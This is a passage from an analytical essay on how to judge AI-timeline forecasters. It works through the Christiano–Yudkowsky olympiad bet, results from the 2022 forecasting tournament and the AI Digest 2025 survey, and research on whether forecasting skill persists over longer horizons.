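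### What Christiano said he would change

Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his views about AI itself. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and a hard takeoff is a sudden jump to overwhelmingly powerful AI.

| Claim | Before | After a gold medal | Change in odds | Implied value with no gold medal |
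| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | × 2 | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | × 2.3 | 28.3% |

Christiano did not give the last column, but it follows from his other numbers. His starting probability has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely he thought each outcome was:

25% = 8% × 40% + 92% × 23.7%

So a failure to win gold by 2025 should have moved his date for transformative AI slightly later. His figures also imply about a 13% chance of a gold medal if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and a 6% chance if it wasn't.

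He said the changes would be "somewhat more limited" if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He gave no figure for this smaller change. If the evidence was worth half a bit instead of one bit, his 25% would rise to 32%.

These percentages are also his beliefs as of February 2022. By July 2025, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, many people had gone far above 40% for 2040, and some gave that probability to dates like 2029. Those people shouldn't move back to 40% or double their odds again, because Christiano's factor of two covered all the progress from 2022 to a gold medal. AlphaProof had already met the silver-medal standard in July 2024, except for the time limit. Anyone who had moved their AGI date because of that result had only part of the change left to make.

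Having forecasters say beforehand how much an event would matter is still valuable, because they then can't wait for the result and call it irrelevant. Most public forecasters have never said what would change their AGI dates, or by how much.

### Why one bit may be too generous

Christiano called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, so the outcome couldn't show much about how intelligence works. Automated theorem proving also had almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in it and it had little economic importance, so a surprise there was weak evidence about whether progress would be smooth in areas where companies were spending heavily. Christiano thought plenty of other questions were relevant to those issues, but he and Yudkowsky could not find one they disagreed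 on.

Both men also made their forecasts quickly. Christiano said that people really want to compare his model of AI with Yudkowsky's, while the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man. He at first considered gold by 2025 completely out of reach, then changed his mind after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. In his 2025 comment on Manifold, he suspected that wanting to stay consistent with that first reaction had kept his final figure too low. But he did not blame the error mainly on this. He wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

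He also pointed out in the same comment that Yudkowsky had picked the prediction of Christiano's that he disagreed with most. A forecaster who makes a hundred estimates will get some badly wrong, and an opponent who gets to choose will tend to find those. Winning on a question the winner picked is therefore weaker evidence of general skill than winning on one somebody else chose.

Christiano originally wrote that if he and Yudkowsky started with equal weight, Yudkowsky should have twice as much weight as him after a win. One commenter thought this was far too large a change, and would have shifted their relative trust in the two men by a factor of about 1.05 for a gold medal and 1.005 for its absence. Christiano replied that the factor of two follows from treating each man's probability as a complete model of the world. He agreed that it was unreasonable as advice and moved the passage to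 a footnote.

A factor of 1.05 is 0.07 bit, so the commenter was counting the bet at about 7% of its full value of 1 bit. At that rate, Yudkowsky would need 14 such wins to double an observer's trust in him relative to Christiano. No formula gives the right discount, but full value is hard to defend because neither man had studied the question carefully. An observer who counts the bet as something between 0.07 bit and 1 bit should trust Yudkowsky slightly more than before, but should not conclude much about his view of when AGI will arrive.

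The commenter also pointed out that a yes-or-no question discards information, because a gold medal in 2022 would have been much more surprising than one in 2025. In the discussion of *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one participant said that a gold medal in 2023 would have made them expect transformative AI well before 2030. With probabilities for each year, an observer could have given more credit for an earlier win.

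### Whether the gold medal revealed anything new

The medal could settle the bet and still be weak evidence about AI. Epoch AI considers the 2025 contest a poor test of new abilities, noting that only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems of medium difficulty or below. Given four tries, Google's publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro could already solve the hardest of the five problems behind the medal, and it got substantial partial credit on two others. The models' proofs mostly followed the obvious approach. The contest also couldn't show whether general language models had caught up with AlphaProof, which had solved a much harder problem the year before.

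Greg Burnham, who wrote that analysis, had published his own forecasts before the contest, and they give some reason to disagree with him. In the preview for Epoch AI, he gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve either the third or the sixth problem. Two language models solved the third. On a logarithmic score, someone who had given that event 20% would have scored two bits better than he did.

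Burnham argues in his defence that the third problem was unusually easy. More than 15% of the human contestants solved it, a higher share than for any third problem in the previous ten years. That is a fair excuse, because the evidence for it comes from human scores rather than the AI results. Still, after OpenAI's announcement, he wrote that language models had improved at proofs and that he "didn't expect that so soon".

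Other people who followed the subject were surprised too. A commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) noted that the Manifold market stood at about 40% just before the news, down from around 85% earlier. Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined OpenAI, he thought a gold medal in 2025 was really unlikely.

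The kind of AI that won is another reason to think the result mattered. Burnham had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold but would have learned little from that win, since AlphaProof only does mathematics. The 2025 winners were language models working in ordinary prose without tools. OpenAI said its model used general-purpose techniques that could help with other work whose quality is hard to check automatically. If that is right, the medal is evidence about a much wider range of tasks than mathematics. But outsiders had no evidence for this beyond OpenAI's statement, and Google had given its model a curated set of worked solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems.

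Much of the disagreement is about which earlier date to compare against. Burnham compared the winning models with what AI could do a few weeks earlier, and the difference was mostly in reliability. Christiano, in planning how he would change his view, compared a gold medal with what he knew in February 2022, when the best AI score on the far easier MATH benchmark was about 7%. By that standard the medal showed great progress, even if most of it had been visible before the contest.

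### How many questions it takes

Christiano wanted "a bigger portfolio of bets", and the arithmetic shows how much bigger it would have to be. Suppose one forecaster gives every event on a list 80% and another gives every event 60%, and 80% of them happen. Each event that happens earns the better forecaster log₂(0.8/0.6), or 0.415 bit. Each one that doesn't costs log₂(0.4/0.2), or 1 bit. The average gain per question is

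0.8 × 0.415 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.13 bit

An observer who starts with equal trust and wants to favour one of them by 20 to 1 needs log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. That takes about 33 questions. Larger disagreements need fewer:

| Two forecasters' probabilities | True frequency | Average gain per question | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% and 16% | 16% | 0.05 bit | 87 |
| 60% and 80% | 80% | 0.13 bit | 33 |
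| 40% and 80% | 80% | 0.48 bit | 9 |
| 20% and 80% | 80% | 1.2 bits | 4 |

The olympiad probabilities were 8% and 16%, so even if Yudkowsky was right about such events, he and Christiano would need dozens of similar bets to settle which of them was better at forecasting them.

These are averages, and luck can easily outweigh them. After 33 questions, the 80% forecaster has only an even chance of having reached 20 to 1, and the 60% forecaster has an 11% chance of being ahead.

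Finding large disagreements is hard, as Christiano and Yudkowsky discovered. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including typical programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect either. He was willing to bet on very rapid economic growth before any AI catastrophe, but noted that such a bet might not pay out until just before the end of the world.

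### Questions that move together

The figures above assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI usually aren't, since a single strong model can raise the top scores on many benchmarks at once.

If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, a standard approximation for the number of independent questions that n of them are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The survey of AI progress in 2025 that Cotra entered had eleven questions. If the forecasters' errors were correlated at 0.5 across questions, the eleven questions provided as much information as 11/6, or about two, independent questions. The true correlation was probably lower, because the survey also asked about revenue and public concern.

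Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand questions correlated at 0.5 are worth no more than two independent ones. Matching 33 independent questions requires a correlation below about 0.03, and at 0.02 it takes 95 questions. An evaluator therefore learns more from questions about different subjects, such as chip prices, revenue and research automation, spread over several years, than from another mathematics benchmark.

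If forecasters say how one result would change their other predictions, the evaluator can avoid the approximation. Suppose Eve gives AI a 40% chance of an olympiad silver medal in 2024 and a 30% chance of gold in 2025, while Frank gives 20% and 15%. Both events happen. Multiplying the ratios of their probabilities favours Eve by 4 to 1. But suppose both had also said they would give gold a 60% chance if AI won silver. Then they no longer disagreed about gold once the silver result was in, so the correct ratio is 2 to 1, or one bit in Eve's favour, all of it from the silver result.

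## Testing whether accurate near-term forecasters hold different long-range views

Likelihood ratios compare forecasters on events that have already happened. To find out whether those results bear on AGI dates, researchers can check whether accurate forecasters hold different long-range views from inaccurate ones. Giving accurate forecasters more weight moves the average date noticeably only if their views differ.

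Two projects have collected the data needed to test whether accurate near-term forecasters hold different long-range views: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and AI Digest's survey about AI progress in 2025, which Ajeya Cotra entered. Neither found a clear difference, but each could have detected only a large one.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their own forecasts and writing up their arguments (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

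By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report it published in September 2025. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. On four AI questions, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened. (QuALITY, the only new name in the table, tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.)

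| AI outcome | Superforecasters' probability | AI specialists' probability | Likelihood ratio | Credit to the specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 1.9 bits |
| Average or total | 9.7% | 24.6% | | 6.0 bits |

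If the four results were independent, 6 bits of evidence would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But they aren't independent, because better language models produced all four. At a correlation of 0.5, four questions provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, which reduces the total to about 2.4 bits, or 5 to 1. The specialists gained this advantage only by being less wrong. They gave an olympiad gold medal a probability of 8.6%, close to the 8% that Paul Christiano had given in February of the same year.

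Superforecasters did better than specialists on climate technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI, where progress was fast.

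Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate group of participants outscored the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant. The institute also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

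Combining participants' forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the groups did. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

Individuals failed to beat the two simple baselines partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who generally expects little to change will do well on a question about a nuclear attack and badly on one about an AI benchmark, and these results can cancel out in their total accuracy score.

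### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The institute then divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of several risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

These were correlations with risk, not with AGI dates. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is

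chance of AGI by 2100 × chance that AGI, once it exists, causes a catastrophe by then

Two people who expect AGI in 2046 and 2060 can easily agree about the risk, since both dates fall well before 2100, while people who expect AGI in the same year can disagree enormously about the risk. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 75% chance by 2100 and the median AI specialist 87%, a ratio of less than 1.2. In a separate study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group 0.12%. Very little of that difference, a factor of about 170, can come from beliefs about whether AGI arrives this century.

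The accuracy scores were also a poor measure of skill at forecasting AI, because they pooled AI with climate, nuclear and biological questions. Suppose that each person's scores on the 38 questions were independent and varied equally. Then the correlation between the total score and the score on the four AI questions in the table would be

√(4/38) = 0.32

Even a fairly strong correlation of 0.4 between accuracy on those four questions and some long-range belief would appear as only 0.13 in the pooled data, below the threshold of about 0.15 for statistical significance with 169 people. The tournament had other AI questions, and ten of them would raise the factor that shrinks the correlation from 0.32 to 0.51, but most of the pooled score would still have come from other subjects.

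### The AGI dates in the tournament

Besides asking whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the tournament asked for the date of "advanced AI". This meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar gives the median answers:

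| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Number of people answering | 27–34 | 12–24 | 5–9 |

Correlating accuracy with these dates would be a better test than correlating it with risk estimates, but fewer than 60 people gave a date for advanced AI. With a sample that small, a correlation would need to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant.

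The superforecasters' answers also converged during the tournament. The standard deviation of their median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, which left less variation for accuracy to explain. The standard deviation for the AI specialists rose by 35%, but there were only nine of them, so one or two people changing their minds could have caused the increase. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This may have discouraged forecasters from giving unusual dates.

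People's AGI forecasts also depended on how the organisers asked for them. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the economy just as much. Those who took the survey had earlier given a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. The different definitions could explain that gap, but not why superforecasters in the same survey gave a 3.8% chance of a year with more than 15% world economic growth by 2070 and only a 3% chance by 2100. The probability for 2100 can't be lower, because that period includes every year up to 2070. If people's answers are this unstable, the correlation between AGI forecasts and accuracy could depend on which answer an analyst chose.

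Across groups, near-term accuracy was linked to long-range views. The AI specialists gave more probability than the superforecasters to the fast progress that happened, and they also expected advanced AI 14 years earlier. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues similarly, treating superforecasters' AGI dates as weak evidence partly because their forecasts of computing power were "very wrong". The comparison gives some support for an earlier date than the one superforecasters gave in 2022, but it covers only two groups and four related questions, all of which came out on the fast side. It is also a poor reason to distrust superforecasters today, since those on the institute's 2026 panel put AGI in 2047, three years earlier than the panel's experts did.

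Another comparison in Hadshar is evidence against the idea that forecasters with good records agree on a date. Samotsvety, a team known for winning forecasting competitions, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The tournament's superforecasters, whose accuracy was also well established, gave 1% and 20.5% on the Bostrom question. Samotsvety answered about three months later, after ChatGPT's release, and used a different test of AGI, in which the system must pass as a highly capable human with access to experts. These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of the 31-fold difference in the 2030 forecasts.

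### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey addresses the question more directly, because it asked the same people for near-term AI forecasts and a date for AGI. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and all the questions were optional (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The organisers recruited the 421 respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks.

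According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The survey's wording was easier to satisfy than the usual definition of HLMI because it covered only cognitive tasks.

The table gives the median forecasts for the end of 2025 and how often people's optional 80% intervals contained the result. Cybench is a set of 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.

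| Measure | Value given when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |

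Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly what good calibration requires. (The OSWorld figure may be from before Epoch AI corrected the result.) But everyone was predicting the same five outcomes, so this amounts to only five tests of the group's calibration, not 684. On revenue, the intervals were clearly too narrow.

The respondents' written reasons help explain the miss on Cybench. Some had not extrapolated the trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions would attract scrutiny.

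Epoch AI compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Higher scores are better.

| Respondents' HLMI date | Mean score on the five benchmarks | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

The people with later dates scored slightly better, by 0.073, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). These figures imply a standard error of about 0.085, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 in favour of the early group to 0.24 in favour of the late group. Any gap in that range would be small compared with the spread of individual scores on the leaderboard, which run from about −6 to 2.

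### Whether the results put HLMI on track for 2030

The AI Futures Project noted that respondents' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030 and that they had been about right on benchmark scores. It wrote that this "would naively indicate" that HLMI is roughly on track for 2030.

The inference fails because people with later dates predicted the benchmarks equally well. The same reasoning, applied only to them, would put HLMI on track for after 2030. The likelihood ratio between the two groups is close to 1, so the benchmark results give almost no reason to favour either group's dates. The project reported the groups' similar performance in its next paragraph, and its use of "naively" suggests that it didn't give the inference much weight.

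The benchmark results could have counted against forecasts of AGI by 2030. People who gave early dates tended to predict higher scores, so if FrontierMath scores had stayed near 24%, these forecasters would have looked too optimistic and their dates less plausible. Scores rose instead, but the results are no less consistent with AGI in 2035 or 2040, because they show how fast AI is improving and not how much more improvement AGI requires.

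The forecasts were "about right" on average, but they erred in both directions. The median forecast was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 20 too low on Cybench and, after the correction, nearly 13 too low on OSWorld. Someone could naively use the low forecasts, including the one for revenue, to argue for a date before 2030.

### Why finding no difference proves little

Both checks could easily have missed a real relationship between near-term accuracy and AGI dates, so concluding that none exists would be just as naive.

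Five benchmarks are far too few to measure skill. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a blog post about a Forecasting Research Institute paper, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell forecasters apart reliably. The five were also related. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated, so someone who guessed high on one benchmark tended to guess high on the others.

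Noisy scores make correlations look smaller than they are. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of dates)

Reliability is the share of the differences between people that would reappear in a new measurement, such as a different set of questions. If reliability is 0.2 for the scores and 0.8 for the dates, the square root of their product is 0.4, and a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and dates shrinks to 0.10. That is too small to detect dependably among the roughly 350 people who answered each benchmark question. Nobody has published the actual reliabilities, but a score based on five related questions from one year can't have high reliability.

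Some of the noise came from the survey itself. It gave 35% as the best existing score on Cybench because the organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, o3's announced 71.7% was the best of five attempts, while the survey's rules allowed only one. Epoch AI was puzzled that the final score was not nearer 90%. Part of the explanation may be that some respondents had started from 72%, although the best score that counted at the end of December 2024 was about 62%. Respondents' accuracy scores therefore depended partly on which starting figure they used.

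A single year of results can also hide differences in judgment, because a tendency to expect fast progress helps on some questions and hurts on others. According to the AI Futures Project, its staff did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected. Jonas Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress. Averaging over all the benchmarks mostly cancels these errors. The staff also did well by predicting a smaller rise in public concern about technology than other respondents did, which is hard to explain by a general expectation of fast change.

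The respondents also had fairly similar views. 90% expected HLMI by 2040, so roughly four-fifths of the "late" group had dates between 2031 and 2040. Only about one respondent in ten was closer to the 2050 forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The survey mostly compared people who expected HLMI soon with people who expected it fairly soon, so it couldn't show much about those who think it is 25 years away.

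Even with better data, a correlation between near-term accuracy and AGI dates could fail to show that forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2045 and good forecasters can partly see this. They might give 2040, 2045 and 2050, while poor forecasters give 2025, 2045 and 2065. Both groups average 2045, so accuracy doesn't correlate with dates, although the good forecasters are much closer to the truth. Comparing average scores or median risk estimates would also miss this. An analyst would need to check whether accurate forecasters' dates are closer together, and then rule out that they had copied each other.

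### What the next results could add

No analysis published in 2026 appears to relate individual forecasters' accuracy to their AGI dates, but the data for such an analysis are accumulating. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the eighth, which asked for AGI dates. As the panel's near-term questions resolve, researchers will be able to compare forecasters' accuracy on AI questions alone with their AGI dates.

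The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. The most direct test of an AGI forecast will be the question of whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the AI specialists will outscore the superforecasters by 3.2 bits, because they gave this outcome a probability of 9%, nine times the superforecasters' 1%. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will gain only 0.12 bits. The specialists' figure is the median of five answers, so even the larger result should be discounted somewhat.

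The Forecasting Research Institute lists other questions that resolve in 2030, including American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. These concern AI's effects on the economy, which are hard to infer from benchmark scores. In its study of people who disagreed about AI risk, the institute had the two sides work together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. These questions should be more informative than a mixture of climate, nuclear and benchmark forecasts, although they were also about risk.

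Researchers will also be able to use the 2030 results to check whether the participants who were most accurate on the questions that resolved by 2025 were the most accurate on those with eight-year horizons. The participants made both sets of forecasts in 2022, so the later questions will test how far ahead they could see rather than how well they kept up with the news.

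## What studies of longer horizons show about forecasting skill

Studies outside AI give some evidence on whether accurate forecasters stay accurate and whether they keep their advantage over longer horizons or on other kinds of questions.

### Whether accurate forecasters stay accurate

In 2018 and 2019 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a competition to forecast world events, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) sorted each season's questions by when they resolved, split them in half, and checked whether the people who did well on the first half also did well on the second.

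| | 2018 season | 2019 season |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average length of a question | 68 days | 87 days |
| Correlation between halves | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| The same, adjusted for timing | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Forecasting skill therefore persists, at least over a few months. With correlations of 0.40 to 0.60, someone who is one standard deviation better than average in the first half will typically be only 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations better in the second, because the rest of the lead was luck or didn't last.

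The timing adjustment matters because forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, which favours people who answer late. Himmelstein and colleagues modelled the accuracy of each forecast as

accuracy = average + forecaster's skill + question's easiness + b × log(time left) + error

and used the skill term to compare people. On a final set of questions that they had held back, skill estimated this way correlated with accuracy at 0.36 in 2018 and 0.55 in 2019. Without the adjustment for timing, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.48. The same correction would help with AI forecasts, such as those made before and after o3.

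Past performance became a better guide to forecasting skill than intelligence tests and education once about 20 questions had resolved. In 2018, however, the number of forecasts a person had made, including revisions, was at first the most informative part of that performance. Accuracy became more informative only after about 40 questions. Few people have 40 resolved predictions about AI, so how often they revise their forecasts may be as good an indicator of their skill as their scores.

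The 2019 results also allow a rough estimate of how much a short record is worth. Participants answered about 55 questions each, or 27 per half, and the halves correlated at 0.60. The standard formula for the reliability of n questions is

rₙ = n·r₁ / (1 + (n − 1)·r₁)

where r₁ is the reliability of a single question. Here r₁ comes to about 0.05, and five questions have a reliability of 0.22. That is close to the 0.2 assumed above for the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. The true figure is probably lower, because those benchmarks were related.

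### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best evidence on longer ranges comes from forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

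The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast assigns every case the same probability, equal to the frequency later observed, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Range | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
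| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists had half the error of the base-rate forecast, while the border specialists had only about 12% less error than the base rate. For countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, the nuclear specialists had given an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from the other forecasters. Of the specialists' nuclear forecasts above 50%, 23% were false alarms, compared with 45% of the others'. The specialists therefore exaggerated the importance of their own subject less than outsiders did, although specialists are often suspected of doing so.

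The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters were nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India and Pakistan (in 1998) and North Korea (in 2006) changed status. The ranges also overlap, so Pakistan's tests count towards the 5-, 10- and 25-year scores of everyone who forecast them in 1997. No change came more than 18 years after a forecast, so the 25-year scores don't show anyone foreseeing an event 20 years ahead.

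To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues also looked for questions about quantities that change slowly and have known causes. They call it unwise to draw sweeping conclusions from the results.

One explanation they consider for the difference between the subjects is that building a bomb depends on engineering, which people understand much better than the causes of secession. A forecaster writing about India, Pakistan and North Korea in 1997 knew what each country still had to do and what might stop it. The forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested a bomb nine years later.

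People who expect AGI early and people who expect it late disagree partly about whether it resembles nuclear weapons or secession in this respect. Specialists may be able to judge how much work remains if AGI mainly needs more computing power and improvements to known methods, but their expertise may help little if it needs ideas that nobody has had yet. We therefore can't use the study to decide how far to trust AI specialists without first answering the question we wanted them to settle.

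It also compares specialists with non-specialists, rather than comparing forecasters who have good records with those who have bad ones. Its closest evidence on whether short-range skill carries over to longer horizons is that accuracy declined faster on the subject where specialists had no short-range advantage. This comparison involves only two subjects, so it is only suggestive.

### Good forecasters and the next hundred years

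In 1997 the same forecasters gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Within | Nuclear specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon before 2022, so the specialists scored better on the first two questions. But the groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years, so knowing who had been more accurate didn't help Tetlock and colleagues narrow the uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy scores were also unrelated to beliefs about long-range risk.

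The specialists' lead also depends on a single outcome, the absence of nuclear war in the first ten years. If one had broken out, their average logarithmic penalty on these two questions would have been 3.21, against 2.63 for the others. Forecasters who predict a late AGI could lose a lead in the same way if AGI arrives early.

Evaluators can check one thing without waiting, which is whether a forecaster's probabilities for different years fit together. If an event has the same chance f in every period, its chance over T periods is

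1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 19% chance of happening within ten years and a 41% chance within 25. In Tetlock's data, people's longer forecasts fitted this formula better than they fitted simple addition. The nuclear specialists' forecasts appeared to fit it best, although a regression found no significant effect of expertise. AGI's chance of arriving need not be constant, so an AGI forecast can depart from the formula for good reasons. But it shouldn't give AGI a lower chance of arriving within a longer period than within a shorter one, as the superforecasters' forecasts did for rapid economic growth.

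### Why there are so few long-range records

In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for more evidence of this kind in the many forecasts that people had made decades earlier. He concluded that he could learn little from most of them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check, because the statistics they referred to had changed or disagreed. For example, one forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but a source counted only those aged 15 and over.

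Even when the outcome was clear, forecasters had rarely given probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline for judging how difficult the question had been. Often nobody had planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Most studies also couldn't show why one method had done better than another. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it treated every statement as a prediction of the year something would first happen, which produced some odd verdicts. He advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

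He found one hopeful result in an unpublished report by the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in an earlier IARPA tournament. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at saying which of two outcomes was more likely. Superforecasters were well above chance, and about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Their skill may decline slowly as the horizon lengthens, but a year is a small fraction of the time until 2047.

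Today's AGI forecasts will be easier to score than the 1964 forecasts if forecasters define their terms and give probabilities. For now, there is too little evidence to tell whether skill at near-term forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, so anyone who says that long-range forecasting works, or that it never does, is relying mostly on anecdotes.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

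Engineers and risk analysts have long had to use expert opinion on quantities nobody can observe. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the "classical model" for doing this. The analyst tests experts on "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst will, and uses the results to weight their opinions on the real question. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, for example, applies the model to whether invasive carp could establish themselves in Lake Erie.

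Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe two scores. The first, statistical accuracy or C, is the probability of seeing results at least as bad as the expert's if the expert's stated probabilities were correct. The second, information or I, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The weight is then

weight ∝ C × I if C is above a cutoff, and 0 otherwise

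The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

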